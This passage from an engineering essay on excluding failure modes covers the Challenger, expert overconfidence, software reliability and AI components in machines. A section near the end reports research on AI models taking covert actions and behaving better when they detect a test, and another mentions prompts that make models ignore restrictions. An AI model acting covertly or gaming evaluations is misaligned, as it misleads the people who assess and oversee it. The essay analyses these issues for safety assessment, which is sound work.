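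The history of other rockets provided better evidence. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk.

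NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probability. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' judgement differed so much from the engineers'. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the shuttle, about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' figure.

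In Feynman's account, reviewers accepted the risk of a booster joint failure flight after flight, on grounds that made it seem negligible, though he does not describe anyone formally ruling out such a failure. Rubber rings sealed the joints, and on some earlier flights hot gas had eroded them or blown past. One ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

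Feynman objected that a safety factor is an allowance for unexpected loads and flaws. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers of the Space Shuttle's boosters had not intended the O-rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied so much from flight to flight. Engineers had a formula for predicting the erosion, but they had fitted it to scattered data, and erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible.

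The standards for the engines slipped in a similar way. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify. Later, NASA gave up this factor of two by limiting certain turbine blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. The cracks could have started sooner, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds. NASA then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them, but objected that nobody knew this well enough.

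### A fault tree with branches removed

In each accident, the people who might have objected saw an incomplete analysis. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree for a car that will not start to test how well people notice such gaps.

The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 delayed starts came from each branch. One group of college students saw the full tree. A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and a third saw one without the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. All participants read that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

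In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) compare students who saw a full fault tree with a second group who saw it without three of its branches. The students who saw the full tree put 39% of failures under those three branches and 7.8% under "all other problems". If the second group had noticed what was missing, they would have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only about 16% there, roughly double the first group's share. They restored about a fifth of the missing 39 percentage points and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

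A second study found the same effect, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start, whatever the reason. Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

The usual explanation is availability: people judge causes as likely when examples come easily to mind, and seeing a branch on the page makes its examples easier to recall. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One was ambiguity, where participants may have been unsure what a listed branch covered and counted some missing causes under it. The other was credibility, where they may have trusted that whoever drew the tree had included the important causes, a fairly reasonable assumption if an expert drew it. Whichever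 explanation is right, someone reviewing a safety analysis faces the same practical problem, because they also start from a tree that somebody else has drawn.

The experiment tested people who read fault trees, and those who draw them may do better. Estimating shares of failures is also more error-prone than spotting a single missing branch. Still, the mechanics' results suggest that experience alone does little to protect a reviewer from these errors. As a simple precaution, the reviewer can write down how the system could fail before looking at the analyst's list.

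### How far to trust an expert who is sure

An expert is well calibrated if events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. Participants were right 81% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1 or more. These were lay people answering general questions, so the numbers do not carry over directly to engineers. But they are a reason not to enter a θ of 0.999999 for a fault's absence just because somebody puts the odds against the fault at a million to one.

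People also set ranges that are too narrow when they estimate unknown quantities. In experiments with many different groups, participants chose upper and lower limits that they judged had a 98% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell outside those limits 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

Engineers have made the same mistake in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, who asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would have happened about once in 128 trials. Their errors were probably not independent, because all seven were judging the same clay, perhaps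 by similar methods. That would make the result weaker evidence that each engineer was overconfident, but it would also make agreement among seven experts weaker evidence that they are right.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a reactor core melting. A later review committee praised the study's advances but was "certain" that its error bands were too narrow, though it could not say by how much. Overconfidence can also stop people from making an estimate at all. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho on engineers who were absolutely certain that they had solved the problems found during construction.

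The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for testing experts before relying on them. Each expert answers questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, choosing the low and high so that they think there is a 90% chance the truth lies between them. The organisers then score how well the stated chances match the results and how narrow the ranges are. When they combine the experts' answers to the real question, they give more weight to those who scored well. With 20 test questions, the truth should fall outside a calibrated expert's range about twice. A calibrated expert would miss nine by bad luck less than once in 10,000 times, so an expert who missed nine would get almost no weight.

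The method can improve an estimate of a bracket's failure rate if there are suitable test questions, such as questions about the recorded failure rates of similar parts. It helps less when experts are deciding whether to exclude a failure mode, because the usual danger then is a mechanism that none of them thought of. An expert whose estimates of fatigue cracking rates are very well calibrated can still forget that a fitter might leave out the locking washers.

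### Exclusions that held

Accidents are a biased sample of engineering judgements, because boards of inquiry are set up only after something fails. Many exclusions have held for decades, such as the exclusion of welded contacts in carbon-contact signalling relays. The Ariane exclusion never caused this failure on Ariane 4. Lions also writes that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures".

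The same organisation can judge some risks well and others badly. Feynman rated the shuttle's software checking as being of the highest quality, unlike NASA's handling of the boosters and engines. A separate group tested the programs as a critical customer would and treated any error as serious, finding only about six in all. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

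Refusing to exclude any failure mode also leaves an analyst less time for the likely ones. The Ariane designers had limited computing capacity, and it is easy to criticize them in hindsight for leaving three variables unprotected.

Neither the accident investigators nor the psychologists counted how often exclusions prove wrong. The closest figure is in the Ariane report, where one of three unprotected variables caused a failure. That can't be treated as a general rate, because the board met only after the rocket had exploded. A proper count would start from a list of every exclusion a firm or an industry made, whether or not anything went wrong. It would also have to record changes in use, since an exclusion that depends on an unstated condition can survive for years until that condition no longer holds, for example because a new rocket is faster.

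Without a count of sound and wrong exclusions, there is a limit to what anyone can infer from warning signs. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 exclusions are wrong, and that a warning sign accompanies 9 of those 10 but also 200 of the sound ones. An exclusion with the sign then has a 9 in 209 chance of being wrong, or about 4%, compared with 1% for exclusions in general. That is a good reason to re-examine the exclusion, but not to reject it outright.

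### Warning signs from these cases

- The probability is extremely small and nobody can show where it came from, as with the Therac-25's 10^-11.
- The analysis covers parts that break at random but assumes that the design and software are correct, as with the Therac-25 and Ariane 5.
- The exclusion relies on an earlier system's record, and nobody has checked what has changed since. AECL had removed interlocks, and Ariane 5 flew a different path.
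- An outside reviewer cannot find the reason for the exclusion, as with Ariane's three unprotected variables.
- Somebody has dropped a realistic test because the part worked before, as with Ariane's guidance units.
- People who work on the system give a much higher probability of failure than the managers they report to, as with the shuttle.
- Something unexpected has happened without causing an accident, and people cite it as proof of a safety margin, as with the eroded booster rings.
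- The definition of a failure becomes looser after failures appear, as with the cracked turbine blades.
- The manufacturer answers a report of harm by explaining why the harm is impossible, as AECL did before the deaths in Tyler.

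## Whether AI failures can be treated like random hardware faults

AECL's analysts first assigned a probability of 10^-11 to the Therac-25 selecting the wrong energy, and after the accidents they assigned 10^-4 per hour to every software event. They did not explain what either probability means for a program, which does not wear out. Safety engineers have three established answers to this problem. Some refuse to use a rate and instead control how carefully people develop the software. Others assume that the software will fail and work out the consequences. The statistician Bev Littlewood and his colleagues hold that a program has a real failure probability, because nobody can predict when it will receive an input that makes it fail. Engineers developed all three for programs that people write line by line, and each has a different problem when applied to AI.

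### Control the rigour of development

The Department of Defense gives the first answer in the software section of its system safety standard. Under that section, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", since most software serves one particular application. Analysts therefore rate the software by how bad the mishap could be and by how much control the software has over the hardware. Together the two ratings fix a minimum amount of development work, called the level of rigour. For a saw function whose loss could permanently maim a hand, they work out like this:

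| Role of the software | Minimum work |
|---|---|
| Controls the blade, and nothing else can step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Controls the blade, but an independent device has time to stop it | The same, without analysis of the code |
| Gives commands that something else must complete, with redundant protection | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
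| Informs an operator who need not act to avoid an accident | Safety testing |
| Has no control and gives no safety information | None |

If a team skips the work in the top row, the analyst must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks someone to accept a High risk. Only software that cannot affect safety is exempt from both analysis and safety testing, and the table has no row for software that its developers think is unlikely to fail.

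DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Dewi Daniels and Nicholas Tudor quote and defend this warning in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that because programs do not corrode or fatigue as metal parts do, a program's reliability should be given as either 1 or 0. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter on each run and gives a wrong result when the counter passes 65,535. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule of three would put the failure probability below about 5 in 100,000, but the next run is certain to fail.

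The rigour of a development process is a measure of effort, and evidence is still needed that the effort produces safe software. Daniels and Tudor cite nearly 30 years of good service from aircraft software developed under DO-178C and its predecessor. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that this is itself a statistical argument, but a vague one. To make the argument properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of those systems achieved the required one-in-a-billion probability of failure, and that following the guidance was the reason. They could then estimate the chance that the next aircraft's software will be good enough, and this estimate could serve as a θ to combine with test results.

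Much of the required analysis can't be done on a trained system. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain that developers normally check software against a specification of what it should do in each situation. In machine learning, the developer chooses a data set and a training objective, and the specification is only implicit in them. Kroll and Berzins ask what anyone can then verify the system against. Reading a neural network's code doesn't help much either, because the code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, and the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training.

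### Assume that the software fails

Medical device makers follow IEC 62304, a standard for software, and ISO 14971, a standard for risk management. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 required them to assume a 100% probability of software failure wherever a failure could lead to a hazard. The severity of the possible injury then determines how strict the development process must be. A 2015 amendment lets manufacturers take account of protection outside the software. Similarly, under ISO 14971, if nobody can estimate the probability of some harm, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and chooses protective measures based on them.

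Suppose a software fault could run an infusion pump at full speed. The manufacturer sets the probability of that fault to 1. If a mechanical flow limiter fails to prevent the overdose in 1 in 10,000 treatments, the estimated chance of an overdose is also 1 in 10,000. The estimate depends only on the limiter, which engineers can test.

The medical approach assumes that software will fail, which sets the probability of failure to 1, whereas excluding a failure mode sets it to 0. Its drawback is that good and bad software get the same probability. It also works only if an analyst can list the consequences of failure. A pump can deliver anything from nothing to its maximum flow, and a network that sorts X-ray images into five categories can at worst choose the wrong category. But an analyst learns very little by assuming that a general-purpose chatbot will fail, because a harmful answer could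 concern anything from a drug dose to a bank transfer. The approach therefore works well for AI only when the AI has a confined role.

### A failure probability from unpredictable inputs

According to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, a fault is systematic in that the same input always triggers it, but failures in use are still uncertain because the inputs are uncertain.

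Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, turn this into a definition. Each possible input d has a frequency in use, Distr(d), and the program's output for it is either correct or incorrect. Let Corr(d) be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The probability of failure is then the total frequency of the inputs that the program gets wrong:

p = sum over all d of Distr(d) × (1 − Corr(d))

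Suppose the saw's builder adds a camera and a neural network trained to stop the blade when a hand comes near. The network detects every hand except those in shiny orange gloves, which it always misses. With the same network, the failure probability per reach is 1 in 10,000 in a workshop where 1 reach in 10,000 involves such a glove, but 100% in a workshop where everyone wears them.

The number holds only under the same conditions as any zero-failure bound, but Ladkin and Littlewood apply them very strictly. The program must start each run from a known state, so that earlier runs cannot influence later ones. Future inputs must also have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Ladkin and Littlewood show why a similar distribution is not enough with the example of a maintenance mode, in which some critical software stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs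 switches this mode on, and the maintainer's records will usually leave it out. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old record.

Causes that nobody has listed as inputs can also make the record unreliable. The developer of one moderately critical program assured its assessors that the program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

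Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, uses these conditions to answer Daniels and Tudor. A program that carries a count from one run to the next does not produce independent trials, so the formula never applied to it. If the program clears its memory before each run, the objection no longer applies. Ladkin compares asking how likely software is to fail with asking how likely a healthy 60-year-old man is to die while taking two steps forward. The answer depends on whether he is on his lawn, at a tram stop or on the parapet of a tall building.

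Statistical testing has worked where its conditions are plausible. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B. The system needed a failure probability no worse than 1 in 1,000 demands, because a hard-wired secondary system backed it up, and engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it met this target. Demands on such a system may come a year apart, so the outcome of one is unlikely to affect the next.

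Treating failures like random hardware faults does not work for software with long and varied runs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than the client's target required on paper. But one trial of an operating system lasts from start-up to shut-down and includes every input and its timing. The exact same sequence almost never recurs, so Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone would show that future use matches the record.

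The two camps have disagreed sharply. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Tudor (2015) wanted the approach removed or at least accompanied by a clear warning that not everyone believes in it. Littlewood, in the same thread, defended the nuclear industry's insistence that the reliability of its critical software be assessed. In their 2022 reply, he and Strigini accept that no test before service can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. But they object to giving up statistics even when the target is modest, because that would leave people with the claim that software is safe because its developers followed good practice.

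The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since neither would let an analyst assign zero probability to a software failure just because nobody has seen it happen. Daniels and Tudor would ask for evidence about how the software was built, and Littlewood would report an upper bound above zero.

### Leveson's objection to filtering by likelihood

All three answers start from software that fails, but Leveson's *STPA Handbook* starts from the whole system, because accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that are all working. Suppose the saw's blade keeps spinning for eight seconds after the motor stops. A worker opens the guard door, the switch and relay work correctly, and the worker reaches in two seconds later, while the blade is still spinning. An analyst checking each part would find no failure mode to include or exclude.

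Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe the steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The analyst names the losses to avoid and draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks how giving, omitting or mistiming it could be unsafe, then looks for scenarios that would lead to this. The analyst never scores how likely a scenario is.

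In the version of FMEA that Rismani and colleagues describe, the analyst rates severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three. A failure mode with a severity of 10, a detection score of 5 and a likelihood of 5 scores 250 and goes near the top of the list. If the analyst has never seen the failure happen and enters a likelihood of 1, it scores 50 and may receive no attention.

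Leveson objects to filtering scenarios by likelihood because, for software, human behaviour and new designs, the likelihood score is mostly a guess. A low guess removes a scenario before anyone has asked what it would cost to prevent. In the coasting blade example, the builder could fit a door lock that releases only when the blade has stopped, which is a good idea whether workers reach in once a week or once in ten years.

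A team that filters nothing out may have more scenarios than it has time to address, and then has to choose by severity or by cost of prevention. For a large AI system, the list could be very long. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and concluded that both methods could usefully structure this work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

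Leveson's objection is weaker against excluding a failure mode because a mechanism prevents it than against excluding one because it seems unlikely. The door lock prevents the scenario by design, just as the slot prevents the saw's bracket from moving sideways, and neither argument depends on a likelihood score. But engineers can seldom make that kind of argument about the inside of a trained network.

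### No readable mechanism

Engineers who exclude a failure mode assume that they can list the ways it could happen and say what prevents each one. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) describes how far this is possible with a trained network. A gap in the training data or a limit of the network's design leaves a weakness, which Burton calls an insufficiency. Certain inputs expose this weakness and produce a wrong output. If the checks after the network do not catch that output, the system does something unsafe.

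The glove example fits this account. After an accident, engineers could discover that the training images contained almost no shiny gloves, add some and retrain the network, but they cannot examine the network beforehand and list everything it will miss. Burton notes that the lack of explainable results also limits causal analysis. The fitter's missing washer on the bracket was hard to think of, but once somebody had thought of it, anyone could work out what would follow. An engineer who thinks of wet gloves, torn gloves and tattooed hands still has to test the network on each one to find out what happens.

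Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a failure once and a good answer the next time. In Ladkin and Littlewood's formula, Corr(d) would then be a probability between 0 and 1. The sum is still valid, but repeating a failed prompt once no longer shows whether a repair has succeeded. If the prompt used to fail one time in ten, it takes 29 repeats without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate has dropped.

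The best argument for seeing neural networks as an extreme case of an old problem is that large conventional programs are not readable in practice either. AECL's consultant inspected the Therac-25's code and still could not establish the reliability of two functions, and ISO's draft for machinery does not allow faults in complex chips to be excluded. Burton proposes combining several kinds of evidence, including measured failure rates, tests aimed at known weaknesses, formal proofs of particular properties and checks during operation. This combination can support a claim that failures are rare, but it seldom gives a reason why a particular failure could not happen.

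### Identical copies and very large numbers

Hardware exclusions are usually modest claims about a fairly small number of parts. The saw builder claims fewer than 2 loose brackets per ten million hours of operation. If 1,000 saws each run 1,875 hours a year, a rate of exactly 2 per ten million hours would mean one loose bracket about every 2.7 years.

Now take an AI system with a failure probability of 10^-7 per query, which sounds similar. At a billion queries a day, it fails:

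10^-7 × 10^9 = 100 times a day

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million queries and the system handles a billion queries a day. A test of 100,000 queries would show no failure 99% of the time, so a developer could exclude the failure mode and then see about a hundred cases on the first day of deployment. By the rule of three, it takes 30 million queries without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10^-7, and even that rate allows a hundred cases a day. How much this matters depends on the failure, since a hundred wrong insulin doses could kill people while a hundred garbled recipes would be a nuisance.

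The other assumption that copying weakens is independence. Random hardware faults strike different machines at different times, so a fleet rarely loses many at once. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a fault rate of 10^-6 per hour. There are 499,500 pairs of machines, and each pair fails in the same hour with probability 10^-12, so the chance that two machines fail in a given hour is:

499,500 × 10^-12 ≈ 5 × 10^-7

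That is about once in 230 years. Copies of a trained network share every weakness, so one condition that reaches them all can make them all fail. The table compares the hardware faults with a shared triggering condition that also occurs once in a million hours.

| | Independent hardware faults | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each machine | 1 per million hours | 1 per million hours |
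| Average for the whole fleet | 1 failure per 1,000 hours | 1 failure per 1,000 hours |
| Typical pattern | One machine about every six weeks | All 1,000 machines together, about once in 114 years |
| Chance that ten or more fail in the same hour | about 3 × 10^-37 | 10^-6 |

An analyst who looks only at average failure rates cannot tell the two fleets apart. A record without failures is also much weaker evidence of reliability in the second fleet. Its machines accumulate 87.6 million hours over ten years, and there is a 92% chance that the shared trigger never occurs in that time. If it doesn't, an analyst who wrongly treats those hours as independent would use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 3.4 per 100 million hours, when the true rate is 100. Because the machines all fail at once, they have provided only 87,600 independent hours, and the correct bound is about 1,000 times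 higher.

Most real cases lie between the two columns. The saws' cameras see different hands at different times, so an unusual tattoo makes one camera miss a hand on one day. But if a big supplier switches to shiny orange gloves, cameras in hundreds of workshops start missing hands in the same week. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) treats AI as a dependent failure mode and questions the usual assumption that failures are independent.

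Conventional software has the same weakness, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 showed. The best reply, also from conventional software, is to use two systems that different teams have developed separately. In the best-known test of this idea, which Daniels and Tudor recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had separate programmers write versions of the same program. The versions were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions was still 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. Separately trained networks may bring a similarly useful gain, though one much smaller than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. The gain could be smaller still if the developers used the same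 public data.

### Inputs that shift

Every exclusion is valid only under certain conditions, which the bracket's record lists as limits on hours and vibration. For a trained network, the main condition is that future inputs resemble those in training and testing, which is much harder to write down as a limit. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore only an approximation, because it depends on an unknown mix of harmless and critical situations. Kroll and Berzins expect performance to be lower in real use than in the laboratory, because a finite data set cannot cover every situation in the world.

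The inputs to an AI system can change after release. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, give the example of a program that classifies social media posts by mood and becomes less accurate as slang changes. They regard this as a kind of ageing and want to apply the usual measures of hardware reliability, such as failure rate and mean time between failures.

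Comparing AI failures to hardware faults is useful because it helps a system's owner expect decline and schedule checks, but the comparison fits some AI failures better than others. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate their approach with status data from services such as OpenAI's. Service outages are quite like machine breakdowns because people notice them at once and can count them. A confident wrong answer may go unnoticed for months, and failure rates leave out errors that nobody has noticed. Metal also ages gradually, and engineers know roughly how fast a crack grows.

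A more precise reply is to measure the failure probability separately for each kind of input, as Valiaveedu suggests for ranges of sensor readings. Suppose tests show that the camera misses 1 bare hand in 100,000 and 1 hand in an ordinary glove in 10,000. If 10% of reaches involve gloves, the overall figure is:

0.9 × 10^-5 + 0.1 × 10^-4 = 1.9 in 100,000

If the workshop changes its rules and the share of gloves rises to 80%, the same measurements give 8.2 in 100,000 without repeating the tests. This works when familiar inputs become more or less common, but not for shiny orange gloves, which belong to neither category and nobody has tested.

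### People who search for the triggering input

Littlewood's formula treats the next input as a random draw from normal use. But people, unlike vibration acting on a machine, can deliberately search for weak points. They look for prompts that make a language model ignore its restrictions, or stickers that make a car misread a road sign. Mishra and colleagues list such attacks among the failure modes of AI. How often a triggering input occurs in normal use hardly matters to someone searching for it. A skilled attacker may take an afternoon to find a failure that occurs once in ten million random queries, and if the attacker publishes the prompt, anyone can cause the failure at will.

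A low failure rate in ordinary use therefore cannot justify excluding a failure that someone wants to cause. Engineers have long assessed deliberate failures separately. The exclusion record for the saw's bracket, for example, leaves deliberate tampering to another entry in the analysis. The same separation makes sense for AI, as long as the analysis includes a completed entry for deliberate failures.

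The best reply is that resistance to attack can also be measured, by effort instead of frequency. Safe manufacturers have their products rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. An AI developer can similarly report how many skilled people tried and failed to produce a given behaviour, what access they had, and how many hours they spent. Such a result is useful to a reviewer, but it covers only those attackers and the techniques they knew. It doesn't justify ruling out the behaviour, just as a 15-minute rating doesn't show that a safe is burglar-proof.

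### Updates that end the relevance of past records

Excluding a failure mode also assumes that the part stays the same. Daniels and Tudor insist that a reliability claim applies only to the tested version running on the same hardware, and that after any change the data must be collected again unless someone can justify reusing the old data.

When makers change hardware, they can usually tell which exclusions the change affects. If the saw builder switches to different bolts, the entry about vibration must be reviewed, but not the one about flying timber. Retraining a network can alter all of its internal numbers at once. An update meant to improve the recognition of gloves could make the camera worse at recognising bare hands, and no drawing shows which behaviours are unchanged, so every exclusion for the network must be reviewed. Some systems keep learning during use, and Valiaveedu considers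 it important to compare these systems with the original after each adjustment.

Mishra and colleagues view updates more favourably, describing AI systems as "better than new" because developers intend each release to outperform the last. That is a reasonable expectation for average performance, but an exclusion concerns a single failure mode, which can get worse while the average improves.

The best reply is to keep the version fixed. A network that a machine builder installs and never changes is more constant than a metal part, because its stored numbers do not corrode. A customer who uses a model over the internet may not have that choice. Evidence from one version can also carry over to the next if there is good reason to believe the new one is no worse, though Zhao and colleagues' calculations for self-driving cars show that even a small doubt can require a lot of new testing.

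### Behaviour that differs under test

Every zero-failure bound depends on the system behaving the same way in testing as in use. For hardware, this mainly requires testing under realistic loads. But some AI models behave differently when the input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers tried to train OpenAI's models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found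 that these references to testing reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the researchers could not say exactly how much.

Anthropic reports in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that when researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of 1,000 real cases but behaves well whenever the input looks like a test, as 95% of the test cases do. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 20,000. A test of 10,000 cases would show no failures 61% of the time, and the rule of three would then put the failure probability below 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true value. If the model behaved the same way in testing as in real use, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 22,000. If every test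 case looked like a test, the results would put no bound on the real failure rate, however many cases were run.

Systems that behave differently when tested are older than AI. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. The best response for AI is likewise to collect evidence from real use, or from tests that are indistinguishable from it. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the test detection into the software, where an investigator could find it. Test detection in a language model can arise from training without anyone intending it, so engineers have no line of code to remove.

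### Missing history or missing mechanism

By the standard engineers apply to hardware, the lack of a failure history cannot be the main obstacle to excluding an AI failure, although people often object that AI systems are too new to have one. The rules for machinery, railways and process plant accept exclusions without a measured failure rate, and aviation rules forbid using probability to justify them. For example, engineers can exclude welding of the carbon contact in a signalling relay because carbon does not weld to metal, which was already true before any of these relays had been in service.

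Some AI systems also have a long record of use. If a model answered a billion queries in a day and none led to a certain failure, and someone would have noticed if one had, the rule of three would put the probability of that failure below 3 in a billion per query. But it is hard to know whether that record applies to tomorrow's queries or to the next version of the model. Engineers can make this judgement for a bracket because they know how brackets fail, so they know that a larger motor matters and a different paint colour doesn't. Without knowing the mechanism of a failure, they cannot tell which changes matter, so they have no principled way to decide which future uses a record covers.

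The missing mechanism is therefore the greater obstacle to an exclusion. There are two serious objections to this conclusion.

Knowledge of failure mechanisms also comes from history. Engineers understand fatigue because bridges, axles and aircraft broke and people examined the pieces, and a carefully studied collection of AI failures could in time provide similar knowledge. This kind of history differs from the count of failures and operating hours used to calculate a failure rate. To understand a mechanism, engineers need failures that someone has traced to a cause. A developer who logged a billion queries a day without a failure would still not learn why the model fails when it does.

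The other objection is that understanding how a system works has never guaranteed that engineers will rule out the right failure modes. Ariane's engineers could read their code and knew how a variable could overflow, yet they left unprotected a variable that overflowed in flight. But because the code was readable, other people could find the mistake. The inquiry board could identify the exact assumption that had held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. If the saw's camera misses a hand, an investigator may only be able to say that the training images were probably to blame.

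AI failures can sometimes be treated like random hardware faults if the assessor claims only a limit on the failure rate, rather than ruling out a failure mode. Engineers at Sizewell B showed by testing that the protection software would fail in no more than 1 of 1,000 demands. An assessor could make a similar claim for a trained network without understanding its inner workings, provided that the version is fixed, its use is stable and well described, and somebody reliably notices failures. The obstacle is then the missing failure history, which can be collected with enough time and money. A camera on one type of saw might meet these conditions, but a general-purpose model does not if strangers use it for all kinds of tasks and its developer updates it every few weeks.

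Engineers can exclude some AI failure modes on the same grounds as hardware faults, because the mechanism that prevents them lies outside the network. A network that can only choose between "stop" and "run" cannot reverse the motor, whatever it has learned. If a mechanical governor limits a robot arm's speed, no network output can make the arm exceed that limit. Kroll and Berzins describe the general form of such a claim, that any behaviour within specified bounds is safe, but warn that it depends on assumptions about those bounds that may be hard to validate. Protection for AI components in machines usually starts with external mechanisms such as governors because engineers can check them in the same way as a bracket.

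## Excluding a failure mode of an AI component in a machine or vehicle

Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets at 1.5 metres per second along aisles where people also work. It has a camera and brakes when a neural network detects somebody in its path. The analyst's list of failure modes includes "The detector misses a person crouching in the robot's path, so the robot does not brake." Nobody has seen this happen, and the analyst must decide whether to exclude it. Engineers face the same decision with any learned detector that protects people.

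The developers' judgement that the network would detect a crouching person is not enough for an exclusion. They may feel sure because it found everyone in the demonstrations and a crouching person is still a person, but nobody can point to the part of the network that makes it respond to a crouching figure. For the saw's bracket, the builder could name each failure mechanism and what prevented it.

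There are also good reasons to expect the detector to miss a crouching person. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes errors in computer vision to gaps in the training data, a bias towards common cases and accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The robot's detector might similarly have learned to look for a head well above the floor. Good average results could hide this. If 1 person in 500 is crouching, a detector that finds 99.9% of all people could still miss half of those who crouch.

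The engineers can deal with the entry by blocking the path from a miss to an injury, restricting where and how the robot works, proving a property of the network, testing the network enough to bound the miss rate, or arguing from an earlier model. Only the first two can remove the danger without relying on the network.

### Block the path to harm

The robot's maker can add a laser scanner that measures distances in a horizontal plane about 20 cm above the floor and stops the robot when anything, whether a person or a box, comes too close. The scanner therefore does not need to recognise people. It contains no learned component, and an independent body has certified it for protecting people.

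At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.45 m in the 0.3 seconds that the scanner and brakes need to react. If it then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, the total stopping distance is:

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 m

A protective zone of 1.5 m is 0.3 m longer than the stopping distance. A heavier pallet that reduced the deceleration to 1 m/s² would increase the stopping distance to about 1.6 m, more than the zone allows, so the exclusion is valid only up to a maximum load.

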